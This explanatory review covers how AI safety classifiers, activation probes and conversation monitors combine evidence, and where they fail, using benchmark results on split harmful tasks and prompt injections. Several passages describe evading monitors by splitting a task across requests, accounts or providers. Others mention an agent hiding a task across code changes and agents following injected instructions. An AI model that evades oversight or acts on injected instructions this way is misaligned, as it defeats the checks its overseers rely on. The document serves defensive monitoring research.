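- *Sliding-window average*: the average over T neighbouring tokens, (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₜ₋₁) / T with t = T, for whichever starting position i makes it largest.

These rules can disagree completely. Here are three invented texts of 12 tokens each, with a window of three tokens:

| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Sliding window |
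|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on one token, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | **6** | 2 |
| 4 on three neighbouring tokens, 0 on the rest | 1 | 4 | **4** |
| 1.5 on every token | **1.5** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rule ranks a different text as the most harmful.

Mean pooling is additive over positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property to draw heat maps of the token scores. These scores average exactly to the probe's overall score, but a high score on one word may be due to the words before it.

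The maximum token score works as an OR rule, because it exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one token's score does. Blocking a conversation if any message is flagged applies the same rule to messages instead of tokens, and it makes false alarms more likely as conversations get longer. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it flags about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 messages. The sliding window adds scores within each window and applies the OR rule across windows.

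None of the three rules detects accumulation. In the earlier example, eight messages scored 0.15 each, and only their total crossed the threshold of 1. Their mean and maximum are both 0.15, the same as for a single message. To catch such cases, a system needs a running total or a language model whose activations reflect what has built up.

Warnings also affect the score differently under these rules. Most language models process text from left to right, so text added at the end cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. Under the maximum, a warning placed after the two cleaning tips therefore cannot lower the score, however clear it is. Under mean pooling, the warning can lower the score, but so can unrelated text, such as a paragraph about the weather.

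Kramár and colleagues developed a rule called MultiMax, which uses several sets of weights, called *heads*, takes each head's maximum over all tokens, and adds the maxima. Suppose one head gives 1 only to bleach tips and another gives 1 only to ammonia tips. Two tips of the same kind then score 1 in total, while one of each scores 2, so a threshold of 1.5 flags only the mixed pair. Training is not guaranteed to produce heads that separate the two kinds of tip this way.

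### Long texts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The long test inputs combined a short request with ordinary code, often around 900,000 tokens of it.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
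| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average and then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention-weighted average in windows of 10 tokens, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because a longer text dilutes a phrase's contribution. The three-token phrase in the earlier example produces a mean of 1 in a text of 12 tokens, but 0.01 in a text of 1,200.

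An attention-weighted average reduces the dilution of relevant tokens but doesn't prevent it in long texts. It learns which tokens matter and gives each one a weight proportional to the exponential of a relevance score. If one token has a score of 8 and all others have 0, it gets 99.6% of the weight among 12 tokens but only 0.3% among 900,000.

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, since every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token text would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token text 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes many isolated spikes without diluting a harmful passage. Training on long inputs worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

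These percentages depend on thresholds that Kramár and colleagues set using short inputs. A separate threshold for long inputs could improve some of the worst results.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) finds a similar effect of length in a different task, detecting false statements in long answers. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. (The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher score than a good one.)

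McKenzie and colleagues got the opposite result. They used probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. Mean pooling and two weighted averages did best, and the maximum did well only on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, but may depend on particular words in the medical dialogues. So the better pooling rule depends on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few words or spread across the conversation, which a developer may not know in advance.

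A guard model that reads the whole text needs no such rule. It is not additive in the words, since how it classifies one sentence can depend on any other. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% of them, compared with 26% for the probe with ten-token windows and 63% for the linear probe with mean pooling. It also flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the windowed probe and 8% for the linear probe.

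Even a classifier that receives the whole text may fail to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the attacks in long inputs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. No classifier can use text it doesn't receive, such as a related request in another conversation.

### Multiplying activations

A probe can also include interactions directly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose *truncated polynomial classifiers*, which add products of activations to a linear probe. They first average each activation over all tokens, which gives a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on. The score is

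w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The first two terms together form an ordinary linear probe. The third term contains every pair of activations, the fourth every triple, and so on up to groups of five.

Giving every product its own weight would be impractical. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per token in the layers used, so the pairs would need 29 million weights and the triples 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore compute each higher term from 64 weighted sums of the activations, raising each sum to the second, third, fourth or fifth power. The whole classifier has 1.4 million weights. Even one such sum, once squared, can represent an interaction. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are each 0 or 1, then (z₁ − z₂)² is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

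Training proceeds in stages:

1. Train the linear probe and fix its weights.
2. Add the term for pairs, and train only its weights, so that the two terms together classify the prompts as well as possible.
3. Fix those weights too, and repeat for triples and larger groups.

Because each stage produces a working classifier, the calculation can stop early. After each term, the system converts the total into a probability of harm and adds the next term only if that probability isn't close enough to 0 or 1. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the system stops after the linear term for a prompt with a probability of 0.97, but adds the term for pairs for a prompt at 0.60. Early stopping often matched the accuracy of the full classifier while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

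Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from four language models. The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

| Language model | Linear probe | Polynomial, up to groups of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
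| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small, and the test set has only about 1,700 prompts, so they could be partly due to chance. For Qwen, the polynomial gained 1.85 points on validation prompts taken from the training collection, but almost nothing on the test set. For Llama, a simpler probe that uses only pairs scored 84.78, slightly better than the polynomial.

Some differences were larger than the averages. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private information and on prompts about social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a dataset not used in training, the polynomial's F1 score was 57.7, against the linear probe's 46.3. Higher terms may therefore matter for particular kinds of harm even when they hardly change the overall score.

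The interactions in this classifier are between the language model's neurons, not between parts of the text. In one openly harmful request, the strongest pairs of neurons each added 0.005 to a total score of about 18. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations have no obvious meaning to humans.

Products of averages can still capture some interactions between distant passages. Suppose one neuron is active only in bleach tips and another only in ammonia tips, and all tips are equally long. For a text with one tip of each kind, both averages are 1/2 and their product is 1/4. For a text with two bleach tips or two ammonia tips, one average is 1 and the other is 0, so the product is 0. The product distinguishes the mixed text from the other two, as the crossed pattern requires, which a weighted sum of the same averages cannot do.

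But dilution weakens products even more. If harmless text makes the document ten times as long, each average falls to a tenth of its value and the product to a hundredth. Sliding windows might reduce this problem, but Oldfield and colleagues did not combine them with their method.

### Reading an answer together with its prompt

The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier system checked prompts and answers separately and blocked an exchange if either check flagged it. This system can miss an answer whose harmful meaning is clear only from the prompt, and some users deliberately prompt models to produce such answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces the two checks with an *exchange classifier*, which first checks the prompt alone, then repeatedly checks the prompt and the answer so far together as the model writes.

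Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways past the classifiers and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure means that a method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Computing cost relative to the earlier system |
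|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The separate classifiers had a failure rate 2.1 times that of the single exchange classifier, but this ratio is very uncertain. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the combined 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 failures would have a 24.5% chance of being one of the exchange classifier's. The chance that it has two or fewer is then

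0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

So a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in four even if there were no real difference. The exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with an exchange classifier that is anywhere from twice as vulnerable to 19 times less vulnerable. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats failures as independent, and a tester who finds one weakness may then find related ones.

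The three systems that read prompt and answer jointly had 8 failures in total in 993,000 queries. If all the systems compared were equally vulnerable, these three would do this well or better only about 4.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence, but Anthropic also changed other things. The later systems used newer classifiers, and half of the eight questions were new.

Two differences also confound the comparison between the separate classifiers and the first exchange classifier. The earlier system checked answers with a smaller model, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 for both prompts and answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more capable classifier rather than from reading prompts and answers together. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic considers the second difference unimportant because the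 classifiers had mattered most for robustness in earlier tests.

Because the exchange classifier required extra computation, Anthropic used a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the first cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check and passes on about 5.5%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra computation at about 1%. The weakness of any cascade is that the second classifier never checks exchanges that the first one labels harmless.

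For suspicious exchanges, the final score is additive in the two classifiers' log-odds:

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the exchange classifier's score.

Both classifiers judge the answer in the context of the prompt, so adding their scores does not split the total into one part from the prompt and another from the answer. The sum helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

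The probe also has to handle exchanges that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. A harmless exchange may start with the same words. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to give the shared beginning a 50% probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Anthropic instead weights each token's error by the exponential of the probe's score, averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens. A token with an averaged score of −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one with +3. The probe can therefore rate the beginning as harmless and still flag the exchange once the harmful part appears.

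### What the prompt alone predicts

A dataset that labels prompts and exchanges separately can show how much information a classifier lacks when it reads only the prompt. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The prompts came from public datasets that label each one malicious or benign. A language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked a sample of 1,050.

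Of the 41,944 exchanges, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful. The prompt label and the exchange label agreed in only 50.46% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06.

The low agreement between prompt and response labels mainly reflects how rarely the models complied, so it doesn't show that the prompt hardly matters. The datasets label 53% of the prompts as malicious. Even if every harmful response followed a malicious prompt, the two labels could agree in only about 51% of cases. The published figures imply that about 97% of harmful responses followed a malicious prompt. This is close to an AND pattern, in which harm requires both a malicious prompt and a model that complies.

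A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would therefore prevent nearly all of the harm, but it would also block about 14 safe responses for each harmful one. Users would lose less if many of those safe responses were refusals, since blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway makes little difference to them.

Models also differ in which prompts they comply with. There were 509 prompts to which at least one of the seven models responded harmfully. Only one model did so for 159 of these, and all seven did for 18. A harm score for the prompt alone can therefore at best describe an average over models.

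Mishra and colleagues also trained five classifiers on complete exchanges and tested them with and without the response. They measured *AUPRC*, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as a classifier catches more of the harmful cases. Random guessing would score about 0.04 here.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
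| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers did far better than guessing, but more than half of their flags were wrong. Llama Guard, which did best when it could read the response, was nearly useless without it. This is partly because Mishra and colleagues always gave it a response to read in training, and a classifier trained that way may never learn to use the prompt by itself. They did not train any classifier on prompts only, so the figures in the middle column probably underestimate what a prompt can predict.

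The prompt labels also mix two meanings of "malicious". In one source dataset it means a request for something harmful, and in two others it means an attempt to override a model's instructions, which need not lead to a harmful answer. This difference explains some of the disagreement between prompt labels and exchange labels.

The classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their final AUPRC after reading the first 30% of a response's tokens. Most of the information in the response therefore appears early, and a system could often stop a harmful answer long before the end. The tests used single prompts, with no deliberate attempts to delay the harmful part.

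Mishra and colleagues tested the prompt alone and the full exchange, but not the response alone, so the gain from adding the response is not evidence that the two have to be read together. An answer that gives detailed instructions for a crime may be recognisable as harmful without its prompt, and adding separate scores for prompt and response might then give the right verdict. Researchers could measure how much of the gain depends on joint reading by scoring the responses alone in the same dataset and comparing the full-exchange results with an additive combination of the two separate scores.

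## Harmful tasks split across separate requests

A *split request* is a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless. No check that judges one request at a time can reliably catch it. Exchange classifiers have the same limitation because they evaluate an answer with its own prompt but not with a related request in another conversation. A *stateful monitor* judges each new message together with earlier ones. In tests, stateful monitors catch more split tasks than single-message checks, but single-message checks still catch more than expected, given that each request is supposed to look harmless.

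### Documented cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80 to 90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that they breached a small number of these organisations. Anthropic wrote that each of the separate tasks "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" (quoted on the blog mbgsec, 2025).

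Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that Anthropic stopped the campaign partly by finding and banning the accounts involved. A provider can therefore sometimes recognise a split task by examining whole accounts. How often this works is unknown, because unnoticed campaigns are not reported.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every stage of recruitment. Requests for help with a cover letter or an interview question are ordinary. The harm came from the false identity, which a single request might not reveal.

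More recent reports also describe misuse by operation or by account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In a separate study, Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they coordinate the work, and no longer in technical skill.

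### Three routine steps that breach a privacy rule

Sometimes software does the splitting. In many systems built from several AI agents, one model, the *orchestrator*, divides a user's request into steps and assigns them to other agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, give an example from an office. An employee asks for customer account data to appear on an online dashboard, so that board members can see live figures on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three steps:

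1. Extract the customer records.
2. Convert them to the dashboard's format.
3. Publish them on the dashboard and keep them up to date.

Each step is routine, and no safety classifier in the test flagged any of them. Together, the steps put personal data in an external workspace without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

Let the harm score be 1 if the plan breaches the policy and 0 otherwise. Publishing is harmless without the personal data, and extracting the data is harmless if it stays inside the company, so the first and third steps form an AND pattern. If the agreement were in place, the same three steps would score 0, so scoring the plan correctly requires knowing whether the agreement exists.

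Ahad and colleagues tested 14 such requests. Ten led to plans that broke a policy, although every step had passed classifiers from six families. A language model that read the whole plan, together with rules for tracking data, flagged all ten and none of eight harmless controls.

This result is weaker than it looks. A plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the same language model had already classified it as unsafe, so the model could not miss one. With zero false alarms in eight cases, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. The model also had to cite the policy clause that a plan violated, so part of its advantage may come from having access to the company's rules rather than from evaluating the steps together.

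The paper also presents a theorem that no upgrade to a step-by-step classifier can close the gap, but the proof covers only plans whose steps all pass the classifiers already in use. A new classifier that blocked all external publishing would prevent this breach, but it would also block every legitimate dashboard, which is the usual trade-off when a checker judges parts separately.

### How little the parts can reveal

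In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) present *DecompBench*, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as data theft and financial crime. They designed the tasks to be divisible and had a language model divide each into three to nine subtasks, six on average. They showed the subtasks one at a time to three guard models, which labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of them benign. In a sample of 150 subtasks, human labels agreed with the guard models' labels 95 to 99% of the time.

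If a guard model flags 3% of the subtasks in a set of harmful tasks, and the tasks have six subtasks on average, it flags at least one subtask in at most 6 × 3% = 18% of the tasks. A system that stopped a task at the first flag would therefore miss at least 82% of the harmful tasks. The flags would be useless for detecting the rest if the guard model flagged the steps of ordinary office work just as often.

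The agents also refused split tasks much less often than whole ones. Six of the seven refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17% of the split ones, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent refused any one of its subtasks. The seventh refused 24% of the whole tasks and 2% of the split ones. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared each agent's conversation history between subtasks, as if each subtask came from a different account. The experiment therefore compares the parts with the whole, but does not test whether an agent that remembered the earlier parts would connect them.

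### A benchmark of complete transcripts

A fair test of monitors needs harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide both. Their benchmark has about 6,200 *traces*, which are transcripts of an agent's messages to and from its user and its tools:

| Type of trace | Number |
|---|---|
| Split harmful tasks | 582 |
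| Harmless tasks with several steps | 583 |
| Split harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Split harmful tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections | 2,828 |

In a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The agent follows the instruction in 1,881 of these traces and ignores it in the other 947.

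The split tasks come from an earlier dataset, which divides each task into three to thirteen requests. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools, so the tasks involved no real system.

Each monitor is a language model that reads a trace as it unfolds and scores messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. It flags the trace when a score reaches a chosen threshold, so flagging depends on the highest score in the trace. The main comparison uses AUC, which here is the chance that a random harmful trace gets a higher top score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

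The table shows results for split tasks, with and without harmless requests mixed in, when Gemma 4 was also the monitor. The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless traces. The *harm window* runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful step until the action that completes the task.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
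|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far | The overall intention | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model selects from everything so far | The agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The difference between an AUC of 0.904 and one of 0.960 matters in practice. At the same false-alarm limit, the single-message monitor misses 22% of the harmful traces, while the monitor that rates the overall intention misses 4%. Pramod and colleagues repeated this comparison with eight other models, and reading everything gave the higher AUC each time, by 0.033 to 0.089.

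### Why single messages did so well

The single-message monitor flags a trace only if some message looks suspicious by itself, so it cannot detect a harm that exists only in the combination of messages. Its AUC of 0.904 means that the most suspicious message in a harmful trace usually looks worse than any message in a harmless one, so the individual parts of these split tasks still give some evidence of harm.

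The labels support the same conclusion. Pramod and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 look for the first step in each harmful trace that was harmful in itself, such as entering someone's account without permission. It found such a step in 512 of the 582 traces without added requests, and none in the other 70 (12%). In 312 of the 512, the step came before the agent committed to the final goal.

These counts probably overstate how much a single message reveals. Claude read the whole trace before choosing a step, so it could recognise an action as harmful because of what came earlier in the trace. For example, sending an email may be harmful only because of what the agent put in it ten messages before.

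How additive the dataset is also depends on the harm function. If v measures only whether the agent achieves the final goal, each request alone scores 0 and all of the harm comes from interactions between requests. If v counts all the damage along the way, many steps have main effects and the dataset is partly additive. The second function is usually more relevant to a company running an agent, because the company would normally want to prevent the earlier damage too.

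The catch rates in the table exclude 105 traces (70 without added requests and 35 with them) in which Claude found no step that was harmful on its own. Harm in these traces depends most on how the steps combine, so the catch rates cover only the more additive part of the dataset. The AUC figures include all of the traces.

The way the traces were written may also have helped the single-message monitor. Gemma was shown the final goal when it wrote the agent's messages, so its wording could have revealed the goal. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing Gemma the goal, and the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. But they ran this check on the monitor that rates the overall intention, and 34 of its 40 first flags fell on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions. The single-message monitor reads only the agent's messages,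 where any leak would be, so a leak could still have helped it.

None of the monitors in the comparison adds up the scores of individual messages. The gain from 0.904 to 0.960 could therefore come from weak signals that accumulate, from interactions between messages, or from both. A running total would help separate these explanations, and it would need no new experiment because Pramod and colleagues stored every message's score and plan to release the scores.

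### Flags that come too early

The best monitor in the table put its first flag inside the harm window, which has a median length of ten messages, in only half of the traces. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the best result was 54%. Almost all misplaced flags came before the window opened. Late flags were rare, occurring in at most 3% of harmful traces in a related analysis.

Some of these early flags are only technically wrong. The monitor that rates the overall intention also scores the user's messages, and it often flags a request just before the agent agrees to it. That flag is not counted as correct because the window starts with the agent's message. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's result rose from 17% to 41%.

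They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation for a harmful step, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was on a message with nothing harmful before it. A company that only wants to stop the task would probably welcome flags of the first two kinds, but one that wants to interrupt agents as little as possible might prefer the monitor to wait for a harmful step.

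The published figures are too favourable in another respect. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold for the best timing, using the same harmless traces on which they measured false alarms. With thresholds fixed in advance on separate traces, the best result fell from 50% to 38%. The single-message monitor stayed at 33%, while the monitor that reads everything and rates the current action fell from 43% to 21%.

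The start of the window is uncertain. A model from another company labelled 40 of the traces, and its label for the first harmful step exactly matched the original in 27 of them.

### What the monitor has to judge

A monitor that reads everything can still fail if it rates the wrong thing. The prompt injection traces follow an AND pattern, in which the malicious instruction is always present and the harm depends on whether the agent follows it. The monitor that rates the overall intention had an AUC of 0.521 on these traces, barely better than guessing, because the instruction looks equally malicious whether or not the agent follows it. The single-message monitor reached 0.921. The monitor that reads everything but rates the agent's current action reached 0.985, and the one that works from selected quotations did best, with 0.990.

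Refusals cause a similar problem. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of harmful traces so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. At their usual thresholds, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these copies, the monitor of the current action 47%, and the monitor of the overall intention 95%. The intention monitor gave the refusal message itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10.

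Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose. If a flag stops the agent, it is a false alarm, since the agent was about to stop by itself. If a flag leads to a review of the user's account, it may be justified, because the user did attempt a harmful task.

### Remembering a user's earlier requests

Many split tasks extend over several conversations, so a monitor has to combine what one user asked at different times. Brown and colleagues tested this with requests derived from multiple-choice questions. The harmful requests came from questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the harmless ones from questions they answer. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that judged each request alone, separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on a fifth of the requests raised the AUC to 0.76.

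They then simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. Their stateful monitor scores every request separately, keeps the 30 most suspicious ones for each user, and has a language model read those 30 together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. Much of the benefit therefore depended on how well the model could use the stored requests.

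Accumulation alone could produce a gain as large as the second one. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and the scores of different requests are independent. If a monitor simply adds the scores of n requests from the same group, its AUC is

Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one request)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.71, four requests give 0.87. The observed improvement is therefore not evidence that the model recognised how particular requests fit together. A comparison with summed scores would be as useful here as in the benchmark of traces.

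At a threshold that catches 90% of harmful cases, most flags are still wrong:

| Share of a harmful user's requests that are harmful | False flags, requests judged alone | False flags, stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86% |

Brown and colleagues call these numbers false-positive rates, but each is the share of flags that are false (one minus the precision). The comparison also appears to favour the stateful monitor, because it flags users and the others flag requests. When harmful requests become rarer, a larger share of flags on single requests must be false unless the classifier improves, while the proportion of harmful users can stay the same.

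### What a limited memory leaves out

A monitor could instead keep only a user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when harmful requests are frequent, but fails when many harmless ones separate them, because the monitor no longer has the earlier parts. In the benchmark of traces, by contrast, mixing in harmless requests lowered the main monitors' catch rates by only one to five percentage points, but the traces averaged 42 messages, few enough for a monitor to read in full.

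Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this problem but creates another. It works only if the parts of a harmful task look more suspicious than ordinary requests. Suppose a user has made 400 requests, and two of them are dangerous together but score no higher than the rest. The chance that both are among the 30 that the monitor keeps is

30/400 × 29/399 ≈ 0.5%.

The stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues reads requests jointly, but it chooses which ones to read by how harmful each is on its own, as if harm were additive. It can therefore miss requests that are harmful only in combination. Geneticists make the same mistake when they discard variants that have no effect on their own before testing pairs.

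Giving a monitor more history is not always enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### False alarms and computing costs

Harmful tasks are much rarer in real use than in benchmarks. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a split harmful task, and a company uses the monitor with the highest AUC in the table. The monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 but flag 10% of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That is 99,990 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for each harmful conversation caught. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the harmful conversations, reviewers would still see about ten harmless conversations for each harmful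 one.

A stricter threshold may not be available. Pramod and colleagues tried to limit false alarms to 2% for three of the monitors, testing each on both split tasks and prompt injections. In five of the six cases no threshold worked, because the monitor gave its highest score to more than 2% of the harmless traces. The monitors would need finer or more accurate scores before a company could use them alone on ordinary traffic.

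Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes more computation. For a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a single-message monitor reads 30 messages in total, while one that rereads everything each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465. Rating only the agent's messages reduces this computation. The monitor that stores 30 requests per user limits it further, because the amount it reads each time stops growing once the store is full.

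Longer reasoning helps the monitor little. Across several prompts and two models, asking for step-by-step reasoning made its output 38 to 113 times as long but changed the AUC by between −0.024 and +0.036.

### Several accounts and several providers

A stateful monitor can combine requests only if it can connect them to the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people could defeat their monitor by opening several accounts. They reply that each new account takes time to set up and may need another means of payment, that switching between accounts can look unusual, and that providers could check identities as banks do. Identity checks would also affect most users, who have done nothing wrong.

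It is harder for one company to see what a user does elsewhere. The 2025 OpenAI report that described the false job applications also covers actors who appear to have used models from both OpenAI and another US laboratory. Later that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company increasingly encountered actors who seemed to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such actors may use different models at different points in their work.

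The effect on detection depends on the kind of harm. In the accumulation example, eight messages score 0.15 each against a threshold of 1. A provider that receives all eight sees a total of 1.20, but if two providers receive four each, each sees only 0.60. With an AND pattern, a provider that lacks one necessary part sees no harm, however good its monitor is. Spera's theorem and the leakage bound also apply to providers, since guarantees about each one separately don't rule out harm from the combination.

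Companies can reduce this gap by sharing information. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. But a company usually has to notice something suspicious before it has anything to share, and both companies may miss a well-hidden AND pattern.

### Privacy

A stateful monitor needs stored conversations. Anthropic requires users of its Fable model to let it keep their queries for 30 days to detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm expects this to deter some users who care about privacy. The firm also found that the model's safeguards interfere with routine work by legitimate security professionals.

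Storing only the 30 most suspicious requests would keep far less text, but those requests might still be among a user's most private, since a question about poisons or weapons can come from a worried parent or a novelist. A shorter retention period protects privacy better, but it prevents the monitor from connecting requests made further apart than that period.

### Harm without a malicious user

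In the office example, the employee may only want to give the board current figures. A monitor that checks for malice would then find none, although the breach of the privacy rule is the same. Ahad and colleagues present the request as an attack, but their plan-level check looks for a broken rule, whatever the employee's motive.

Harm can also build up in a conversation between a well-meaning user and a helpful chatbot. Suppose someone describes a business idea, and each reply persuades them to increase the amount of savings they plan to invest by 10%. After ten replies, they plan to invest about 2.6 times the original amount (1.1¹⁰). Each reply might seem like mild encouragement, yet the final plan could ruin the user. This is a case of accumulation because each reply adds the same amount to the logarithm of the planned investment.

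The average score for the replies would not reveal the problem, and a monitor that rates the overall intention would probably miss it too, because neither side intends harm. A more suitable monitor would compare the user's plans at the start of the conversation with their current plans.
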